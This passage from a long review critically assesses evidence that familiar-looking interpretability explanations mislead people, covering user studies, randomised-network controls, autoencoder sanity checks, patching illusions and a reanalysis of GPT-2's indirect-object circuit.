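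To find a trait inside a small language model, the researchers prompted the model to show the trait and then its opposite. They averaged the internal activity over each set of replies and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents the trait. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the interface measures how far the activity at the end of those instructions lies along each trait's direction and displays the scores as a circular chart.

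Each of the 80 participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 saw a chart of the chatbot's trait scores, and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Afterwards, those who saw the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = .042). They were no more confident that they could predict the chatbot's unintended behaviour (p = .525), or its negative unintended behaviour in particular (p = .440). They also did not revise their instructions more often or end up with noticeably different chatbots. Yet they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

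Taken at face value, this result fits the worry about interpretability. People who saw information from inside a model liked the information and trusted the model more, but did not feel any better able to predict what the model would do. But the evidence is weak for several reasons.

- The group that saw the chart already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, although this difference was not significant (p = .193). The change in trust from before the conversation to after it did not differ between the groups (p = .437). If the chart had raised trust, this comparison is where the effect should have appeared.
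- Karny and colleagues list ten comparisons between the groups' questionnaire answers, and only the one for trust after the conversation has a p-value below .05. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result. These ten overlap, so the exact chance is different, but a single p-value of .042 is not surprising.
- The difference of 0.47 points is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.92, so the effect could be close to zero.
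- Nobody saw a chart with false scores. Even if the chart did raise trust, any attractive chart might have done the same.

Before seeing the chart, the participants predicted the scores from their own instructions and misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They mostly overestimated the good traits, and they underestimated sycophancy. However, the researchers compared these predictions with the internal scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour. In the questionnaire after the conversation, participants reported how well they could predict unintended behaviour, but it didn't test whether they could. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the chart made anyone better at predicting how a chatbot would behave.

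### Written reasoning that looks human

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text often reads like a person thinking aloud, so it is a good place to look for errors that come from assuming a model works as a person would. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text affect later ones.

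They used reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. To test what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Participants then read the reasoning up to a certain sentence and had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change that sentence if removed. They also saw what the model wrote instead when the influential sentence was missing.

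In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and not, as a reader might expect, on an earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started to write what it should work out first.

The 80 participants answered 50 questions each and chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Neither their education nor their experience with AI made a consistent difference. On the questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

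This is good evidence that people can't tell how a model uses its written reasoning by reading it, at least one sentence at a time. But Levy and colleagues counted any change in the next sentence as an influence, even one that only affected the order the model presented its steps in. A reader could misjudge many of these influences and still understand how the model reached its answer. The experiment also didn't measure trust, so it shows that people misread familiar-looking reasoning but not that they find it reassuring.

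### When explanations did not win people over

Explanations can also make people trust a system less. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked people to review news stories with help from a system that labelled each story as true or fake. They chose the stories so that the system was right on 75% of those each participant saw. Some people saw only the labels. Others also saw the keywords the system had relied on, how much weight it gave to related articles and their sources, or both. The experiments included 201 people in total.

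Participants who saw only the keywords agreed with the system 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in each of the other groups. Many had expected something more sophisticated and lost trust when they found that the system was picking out words. Mohseni and colleagues see this as a sign that explanations can keep people from overtrusting a model whose logic is poor.

That is a reasonable conclusion, but people may still have been reacting to how the logic looked rather than to how well it worked. The system was equally accurate in every group, yet people who saw only the keywords estimated its accuracy at about 46%. They were also the worst at predicting its labels, getting 54.7% right, compared with 62.2% for people who saw everything. People who saw the same kind of keyword information together with the articles and sources agreed with the system about as often as people who saw no explanation.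 None of the explanations raised trust significantly above the level in the group that saw none, which counts against the idea that people trust anything that comes with an explanation.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people explanations unrelated to how a supposed AI system made its predictions. The 80 participants guessed whether songs had come first or last in old Eurovision Song Contests. They then saw the system's predictions, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song's lyrics.

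With or without these explanations, participants switched to the system's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Ten people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven who had them. On a trust questionnaire with a scale from −2 to 2, the people who had read the explanations gave slightly higher ratings, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55, but only 31 people completed it. The groups did not differ significantly in switching or in their opinions of the system.

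The result is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone in either group changed an answer, so a moderate effect of the explanations would be hard to detect. People had also committed to an answer before they saw the system's prediction, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Their comments suggest that they did not see through the explanations. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although the researchers had said that the system used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

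### Experts and lay people

Most of these participants were members of the public or students, so an interpretability researcher might be harder to mislead. The experiments with experts suggest that knowledge helps people avoid some errors but doesn't reliably make them confident at the right times.

In the first capture-the-flag study, people who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so when right and when wrong, while the other 49 were slightly more confident when right. Chromik and colleagues also cite a study in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and missed problems in the data and models.

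People with prior experience of AI may mainly be more sceptical of it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), experienced participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without experience. They also switched less often from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, at 47.1% compared with 51.0%. The difference was larger when the AI was wrong, so their judgement may also have been a little better.

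In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) studied experts using a model whose reasoning resembles their own. The model judges whether lumps in lung scans are cancerous. It scores features that radiologists use, such as how round a lump is and how sharp its edges are, and bases its diagnosis on those scores. Six radiologists assessed 36 scans. They saw only the model's diagnosis for a third of the scans, the diagnosis and scores for another third, and the diagnosis, scores and example images for the rest. The researchers made sure the model was wrong half the time.

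When the model was right, the radiologists were fairly confident in it whether or not it gave an explanation. When it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise as the explanation became fuller. With the fullest explanation, their own diagnoses improved when the model was right and got worse when it was wrong. They also said they valued the explanations as a reminder of their own criteria. These results are the most direct evidence here that a familiar way of reasoning can make experts too confident, but they come from only six people. The radiologists also saw different scans with each kind of explanation, so some of the pattern may come from differences in difficulty.

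Being able to correct a model's concepts may help. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment on another kind of model, which bases its answers on concepts people have named. Experts who could only look at the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct the concepts and see how the answer changed agreed with its first answer 66% of the time and were more accurate overall. The benefit was less clear for lay people, who agreed with the model more when they corrected concepts, but made better decisions as a result only if the model was inaccurate.

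Practice with feedback can also improve judgement. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI systems that offered answers and explanations. The players were drawn to explanations that contained quotations or shared words with the question, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was correct. Over the tournament, the rate at which teams chose the right answer when the systems disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

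The players had many chances to learn which systems were reliable. Interpretability researchers get similar feedback when they predict the result of an experiment and then run it. This may make them more careful than the people in most of these studies. But they are also more invested in their explanations, because they often come up with them themselves, and Koehler's review suggests that this could raise their confidence further. None of the experiments tested interpretability researchers judging circuits, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

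### How much of the effect is familiarity

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about familiarity itself. Karny et al. and Spillner et al. both compared people who saw an explanation with people who did not. Any effect could come from the explanation's content or simply from its presence. Spillner et al. cite an earlier study in which justifications that conveyed no information had an effect on trust comparable to that of real explanations. If presence alone is enough, an unfamiliar mechanism might reassure people as much as a familiar one.

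Where researchers did vary the content, the results suggest that people care more about whether they approve of a strategy than whether they recognise it. The law students recognised race and gender as things people sometimes use to judge others, and recognising them made the students lose trust. In the fake-news study, the people who saw highlighted keywords understood the strategy well enough that 63.5% of them mentioned keywords when describing how the system worked, but they trusted it less than the other participants did.

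A recognised mechanism should therefore be most reassuring when people also consider it sound, like carrying in addition. This makes people more likely to trust a model too much than too little, because they may feel they can stop looking when they find a mechanism they would use themselves, but have a reason to continue when they find one they disapprove of.

The best evidence for an effect of familiarity on reasoning comes from older research on formal languages. Siu and colleagues describe experiments in which computer scientists trained in the language Z checked specifications written in it. When a specification referred to things in the real world, they tended to reason informally about them instead of following the logic on the page. Something similar could happen to a researcher who sees the word "carry" beside a feature and starts reasoning about school arithmetic instead of the network.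 But the experiments were about logical errors, not trust in an AI system.

Together, the experiments give fairly strong evidence that people accept explanations without checking them well, but much weaker evidence that a mechanism's familiarity itself raises their confidence.

### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to vary it independently of whether the explanation is correct, which none of the experiments above does. One way would be to use small networks that add on a loop of 113 numbers, a task with at least two sound methods. A familiar one is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large, and an unfamiliar one is the angle method that Nanda and colleagues found in their network.

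Researchers could set the numbers inside each network by hand, so they would know for certain which method it used. They would then pair each kind of network with each explanation.

| | Network that subtracts 113 | Network that uses angles |
|---|---|---|
| "It adds, then subtracts 113 if needed" | Familiar and correct | Familiar and incorrect |
| "It turns the numbers into angles" | Unfamiliar and incorrect | Unfamiliar and correct |

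Each explanation is correct for one network and incorrect for the other, so correct and incorrect explanations would have the same wording. Participants would also see the results of a few patching experiments on the actual network. These results would fit the correct explanation and conflict with the incorrect one. Half of the networks in each cell of the table would have a hidden fault that made them give wrong answers on some sums.

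Participants would then answer two questions. The first is how likely the explanation is to describe the network. The table below uses invented figures to show three possible patterns of average answers.

| | Familiar, correct | Familiar, incorrect | Unfamiliar, correct | Unfamiliar, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity has no effect | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Familiarity raises confidence in every explanation | 85% | 55% | 70% | 40% |
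| Familiarity stops people noticing conflicting results | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

The last pattern would be the most worrying for audits, because more experiments on a network would not help people who ignored the results. The second pattern would be easier to correct, since people would still respond to the evidence and only need to lower their confidence in familiar explanations.

The second question, how likely the network is to get particular new sums right, measures reassurance directly. Because faults are equally common in every cell, a familiar explanation doesn't indicate whether a network is reliable, and any extra confidence it produces is a mistake. Researchers could also let participants pay a small part of their reward to see more tests. If Nguyen is right that a feeling of clarity leads people to stop inquiring, participants should buy fewer tests when the explanation is familiar.

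The familiar method is also simpler, so people might trust it for its simplicity. To separate the effects of familiarity and simplicity, researchers could first teach the angle method to a randomly chosen half of the participants and give the others an unrelated lesson of the same length. The same explanation would then be familiar to only one group.

The participants should include interpretability researchers, but there are few of them. An experiment that compared two separate groups would need about 75 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the difference in trust that Karny and colleagues reported. It would need considerably fewer if every participant judged several networks from each cell. Some of the researchers could work out the mechanism from the raw experiments instead of reading an explanation. This would show whether people are more confident in a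 familiar mechanism when they have found it themselves.

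## Control experiments: plausible explanations that should not be there

Readers can't tell from a familiar explanation of a network whether the same method would have produced an equally familiar one for a different network. Researchers can test this by running the method on something they know contains no relevant mechanism. If the method still produces a recognisable explanation, recognising one in a real model proves little.

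*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a control of this sort in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis flagged parts of the salmon's brain as predicting the emotional content of the photographs. It tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

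A search for circuits can produce false explanations by chance. Suppose researchers call a unit a carry detector if, on each of ten sums, it is on exactly when the units column reaches ten. A unit that switched on and off at random would pass with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a search through 10,000 such units would find about ten carry detectors. Testing them on another ten sums would rule out nearly all of them. But more data of the same kind doesn't remove false explanations that arise for reasons other than chance.

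Controls estimate how often a method gives a positive result when the mechanism is absent. In the earlier auditor example, this rate lowered the confidence after a positive result from about 0.95 to 0.64.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The usual control in interpretability is a randomised network, which has the same design as the trained one but random numbers in place of those set by training. *Dead Salmons* describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised copy of BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe could still use the network's activity to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones more often than chance.

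The paper compares the trained network with 100 randomised copies to find out how much of a probe's score depends on training. If *k* copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/101, so a trained network that beats every copy gets a p-value of about 0.01.

On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. A third test examined whether a probe could recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The numbers that represent each word at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than randomised ones,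 and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

The probes were right that the information was there. A randomised network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activity from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn which is which. But this doesn't show that training put the information there or that the network uses it. *Dead Salmons* accepts this point and recommends choosing the control to suit the question. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing shows whether the information is present. Comparing it with the accuracy on a network that keeps the trained word representations but has randomised later layers shows what those layers add, which is closer to what someone looking for a mechanism wants to know.

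### Convincing labels for random features

Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels, then score them automatically. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models.

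The main measure is fuzzing. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. It then reads passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The score is again an AUC-ROC, this time for ranking correctly marked examples above incorrectly marked ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

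Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder. On the largest model, labels for the trained network and for the randomised versions both scored above chance, and their curves overlapped. When the researchers replaced the trained model's word representations with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance, so the measure doesn't give high scores to everything. In the smallest models, the trained network had a clearer advantage over the randomised versions.

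One feature from a randomised network shows how a label can overstate what a feature represents. The label described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. The passages that activated the feature most strongly mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. In each, the feature was active on the letters "Stark".

Features like this are easy to label well because they respond to a single word or part of a word. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and found a difference between the trained and randomised networks that the average label score did not show. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broad features still had accurate labels. In the randomised networks, most features responded to only one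 word or a few, and the broader ones tended to have worse labels.

Any one concept is absent from most passages of text, and Heap and colleagues suggest that randomised networks preserve some of this sparsity and may even increase it. If so, an autoencoder's features could accurately reflect the simple things a random network does to its input. They also cite earlier work in which label scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained models. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless.

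### Autoencoders with random parts

A partly random autoencoder can also score well on a trained language model. An autoencoder normally learns when each feature should be active and which direction in the model's activity it represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set one or the other at random and kept it fixed. In a milder version, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They compared these autoencoders with fully trained ones on four standard measures.

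| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels in predicting when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success in editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The 0.90 for labels is far above the 0.5 that guessing would score, but only slightly above 0.87, so it is little evidence that the autoencoder found the features that the model uses.

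However, the close matches come mostly from the milder version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In one of the models, activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means identical. Turning a random direction by 37 degrees can raise its similarity with almost any target to about 0.6, so the directions could still learn a lot. This version could also learn freely when each feature should be active, which is all the label score depends on. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the activation patterns at random instead, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7, and the editing score fell to 0.63.

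In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well while missing most of the features, including the rare ones that might matter most in an audit. The team presents all its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

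### Patterns that change with the data

An explanation of a trained network can also fit all the evidence and still describe the examples more than the network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to events with dates, such as a battle or a record deal. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

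Anyone who saw only the Quora sentences would have had good reason to call it a song neuron. To check how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activity, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

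The random directions help explain the illusion. BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which a word became steadily more frequent, so not every pattern was an accident of the data. They advised testing an explanation on several datasets.

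In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in small transformers they had trained to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})". The networks' method resembled one that people had written for the task. The first layer works out how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second looks back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

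Researchers often simplify a network's activity before interpreting it, so Friedman and colleagues tested whether simplified versions of the second layer behaved like the original. One version kept only four dimensions of the activity that determines where the layer attends. On familiar arrangements of brackets, it made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The compression had kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for the new arrangements.

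Another simplification made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position, as a tidy description of the algorithm would suggest. This version also matched the original on new arrangements, but not when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. There, the original closed about 75% of the brackets correctly, and the simplified version did slightly better. An error in this direction is more worrying for trust, because someone who relied on the tidy description would expect the network to be more reliable than it was.

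The same problem appeared in somewhat larger models that completed code. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, left 75% of predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, the language used in training, but as few as 61% in other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. These were all small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

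### The same meaning in different words

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much explanations change when only the wording does. Using autoencoders and similar tools for five small open models, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In their most striking results, the overlap between the two sets fell by 73% when they replaced one word with a synonym, and by 95% when a language model reworded the sentence. Both figures come from the worst layer of one autoencoder, for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The average drops over all layers are smaller. For the autoencoders, the table converts the overlaps into the approximate number of features that stayed in the top 20.

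| Model | After one synonym | After rewording the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 14 |

Rewording replaced most of the leading features in two of the five models and a substantial minority in the others. This would matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its features. In Ladner and Althoff's example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen referred to microbial culture, but after a small change of wording they referred to workplace culture.

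Some of the change may be in the model and not only in the explanation. Ladner and Althoff point out that only a robust model should keep the same features, and that GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the paraphrases that substituted a single synonym. A faithful explanation should change when the model's processing does. Dictionary synonyms can also alter a sentence's meaning, since few words are interchangeable in every context. A comparison using only paraphrases that leave the model's output unchanged would be more informative, although the model could still reach the same output in a different way.

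### Patching that creates its own pathway

Experiments that intervene on a network avoid some of these problems because they test what activity does instead of what it resembles, but they need their own controls. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that when patching copies only part of a component's activity, such as a single direction, it can change the model's output in the expected way through a pathway that is normally dormant.

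For example, suppose the activity at one point in a network that does addition consists of two numbers, A and B. A is 1 when a carry is due and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later parts of the network. Raising B would make later parts add a carry, but B is always 0 in normal use. Some other part of the network must therefore determine when to carry.

Researchers now look for a direction that both indicates a carry and affects the answer, and they find the diagonal along which A and B increase together. They take a run where a carry is due, with activity (1, 0), and copy its position along the diagonal into a run where no carry is due, with activity (0, 0). This changes the activity to (0.5, 0.5), and because B is now above 0, the network adds a carry. The researchers seem to have found the carry detector, but A has no effect on the answer, and B is 0 in every normal run. Copying both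 A and B in full would have revealed the mistake, because B would have stayed at 0 and the answer would not have changed.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this kind of patching needs further evidence, but they don't reject it. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that their definition of an illusion is too broad, since it can count even intuitive and desirable explanations, and attributes the illusions they observed in practice to how they trained and evaluated their method. The dispute is about how often the problem occurs and how to recognise it. The example above is enough to show that changing a model's output in the expected direction doesn't by itself identify the mechanism the model normally uses.

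### Four tests of an attention head

Researchers often assign an attention head a role, such as selecting which calculation to do, when several kinds of experiment agree. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) tested whether that agreement is enough to justify assigning the role. It used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five types of simple question, about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The clearest case concerns how Qwen2.5-7B adds and subtracts clock times.

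Quirke disabled attention heads to find those that mattered for questions about time. Disabling a set of five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to these questions by 1.875, making it about 15% as likely as before. On other types of question, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486, leaving the correct answer at least about 62% as likely. The five heads were therefore particularly important for time questions.

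*Decodability.* Next, Quirke used simple classifiers to check what information the heads' activity contained. The classifiers could identify the type of question from the heads selected in Qwen with 77% to 91% accuracy. As with the film reviews, the model may not use this information.

Quirke then disabled the heads and restored their normal activity at only some positions in the same prompt. For the leading head, restoring activity while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% while the model produced the answer. The head therefore acts mainly before the answer begins, as a head that selects the calculation should.

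If the head's activity represents "add", copying it from an addition question into a matching subtraction question should make the model more likely to give the answer that addition would give. The log-probability of that answer did rise, by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But Quirke also copied activity from a question that asked for the same subtraction in a different form. This should not have favoured the addition answer, yet its log-probability rose by 1.338, making it about 3.8 times as likely. Other candidate answers also became more likely. The head had carried over general information about the prompt, and nothing specific to addition.

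Without the control, the 1.209 result would have looked like a fourth piece of evidence for the role. In the adding program, by contrast, copying the carry detector's activity from 58 + 67 into 51 + 62 changed the answer from 113 to 123. The matching control would be to copy the activity from a sum with no carry, such as 41 + 52, which should leave the answer at 113.

The time-arithmetic head was typical. Quirke's main results include eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth. In Llama, for example, restoring one head on questions about digits repaired all of the damage, but copying its activity into another question changed the log-probability of the relevant answer by only 0.001.

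The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type, and many of the transfer results lack confidence intervals. The study examined attention heads but not the other components that might hold the same information.

The method might also have missed a transferable instruction. Quirke inserted activity already known to represent a task into Qwen, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. The same activity had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, and the failed transfers were also attempts to override an explicit prompt. An override did work in a tiny transformer trained for the purpose, but only one of the three training runs produced a network suitable for the test. The results are good evidence that passing the first three tests doesn't guarantee passing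 the fourth, and weaker evidence that these models contain no transferable instruction to add.

### Judging one published circuit

A failed control counts against a type of evidence, but a particular explanation based on that evidence may still be right. If labels score as well on randomised networks as on trained ones, a given feature's label could still be accurate, but its score is no reason to think the feature reflects something the network learned. Similarly, Quirke's results show that ablation and a probe aren't enough to establish an attention head's role, but they don't show which published roles are mistaken.

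The most useful control for a published circuit is to repeat its analysis on randomised copies of the network, with the same search and the same freedom to choose among results. *Dead Salmons* points out that this can take little compute, because the model does not need retraining and twenty randomised copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network. The control is harder to run when the explanation depends on a person recognising a pattern, who must then examine the randomised copies without knowing which they are. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators worked in roughly this way. Without the random directions for comparison, the 80% for neurons would have looked like strong evidence.

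Passing such controls rules out particular alternatives. A circuit that appears only in the trained network probably doesn't come from the structure of the input alone, and one that also appears with a different dataset isn't just a product of the first dataset. A transfer with matched controls shows that the activity has a specific effect in a new context. But these controls don't show that the circuit is the only process at work. The carrying circuit in the adding program could pass all of them even though the program also contains a faulty second routine.

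The results may also apply only to the network examined. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that most circuit studies look at a single model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 typically don't know whether it also exists in the next size up, or in a copy trained from a different random starting point. Biderman and colleagues cite one study that checked across model sizes and stages of training and found that the high-level mechanisms were consistent.

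## Case studies: recognised circuits beside unexplained behaviour

Researchers have gone back to several well-known circuits to check whether the familiar explanation holds up. Disabling or changing these circuits usually does alter the model's answers, so most of them are real in that sense. But the explanations have fallen short in different ways:

- *The explanation is wrong.* The model gets its answers some other way, so the explanation gives no grounds for predictions about new inputs.
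- *It is right but partial.* The model does use the strategy, but other processes also affect the answer. Predictions can fail even on ordinary inputs.
- *It is right only within a range.* It describes the model well on some inputs and badly on others. Someone who knows where the range ends can still rely on it inside.

In the adding program, "it carries" is right only within a range, because the second routine takes over on some sums.

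### Choosing the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, an old model from OpenAI that is tiny by current standards. The task is to complete sentences that mention two people. One begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and continues "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which seemed to follow a simple algorithm:

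1. Find every name so far: John, Mary and John.
2. Cross out any name that occurs more than once: John.
3. Answer with the name that is left: Mary.

Different heads do different parts of this. Some respond at the second "John" because the name has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from John, and a last group attends to the remaining name and copies it into the output. People recognise the strategy at once, although they would not normally need it, because someone who understands the sentence knows that John is giving the drink, so the other person must be receiving it.

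Researchers measure performance on this task by the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Zero means the model gives both names the same probability, and each point multiplies the odds in favour of the right name by about 2.7. On ordinary sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.484, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

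Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the model on sentences where the algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the example, so that both names occur twice. Step 2 then crosses out both names, which leaves step 3 with nothing to output. Yet the model still gives Mary a higher logit than John, by 2.118 on average. If John and Mary are the only options, that average difference corresponds to a probability of about 89% for Mary, which is not the same as answering 89% of the sentences correctly. When another sentence mentions Mary a third time, the difference falls to 1.227, or about 77%.

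The model therefore performs better than the algorithm would. This is good for users, but it is as much evidence against the explanation as an unexpected failure would be.

### A circuit that outperformed its model

Nainani and colleagues also ran the published circuit with the rest of the model disabled. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so a perfect score is 1.

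| Times Mary is named | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the longer sentences, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. This happened because of how researchers test circuits. They disable everything outside the circuit by replacing the activity there with an average over many sentences. In ordinary sentences only John occurs twice, so only the path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition has much effect, and the published circuit includes no such path from the other words. In the longer sentences Mary also occurs twice, and the second "Mary" should activate those heads too, but the test has disabled its path. The circuit can detect only the repeated "John", so it always steers attention away from John and outputs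 Mary.

In the full model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". When the circuit runs alone, the same head attends to John more than twice as much as to Mary.

An auditor who trusted the algorithm would have expected the model to fail on these sentences, while one who trusted the isolated circuit would have expected it to do almost as well as on ordinary ones. The model's actual performance fell between these two predictions.

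Nainani and colleagues draw a favourable conclusion from repeating the search for a circuit on the longer sentences. They found that the model uses all 26 heads again, in much the same roles. The only additions were 10 connections for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. The extended circuits account for about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. This is good evidence that components found on one kind of sentence also matter on another. Starting from the published circuit would have saved time for anyone studying the longer sentences.

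Although the model reuses the same parts, the three-step algorithm still doesn't explain its behaviour. When both names can set off the heads that detect repetition, the three steps don't specify which name the model suppresses. Word order seems to be part of the answer. The model does better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and one head attends mostly to whichever name came first, though that is a poor guide to who receives the drink. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the explanation to future work.

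The three-step algorithm is therefore correct only for sentences in which one name is repeated. The published circuit is correct but incomplete on the longer sentences, because it lacks connections that the model uses there.

### Addition without carrying

Arithmetic allows a clearer comparison with people, because most people learned the same method at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million features, many of which people can label. For a given prompt, they traced how these features influenced one another, then changed some of them in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

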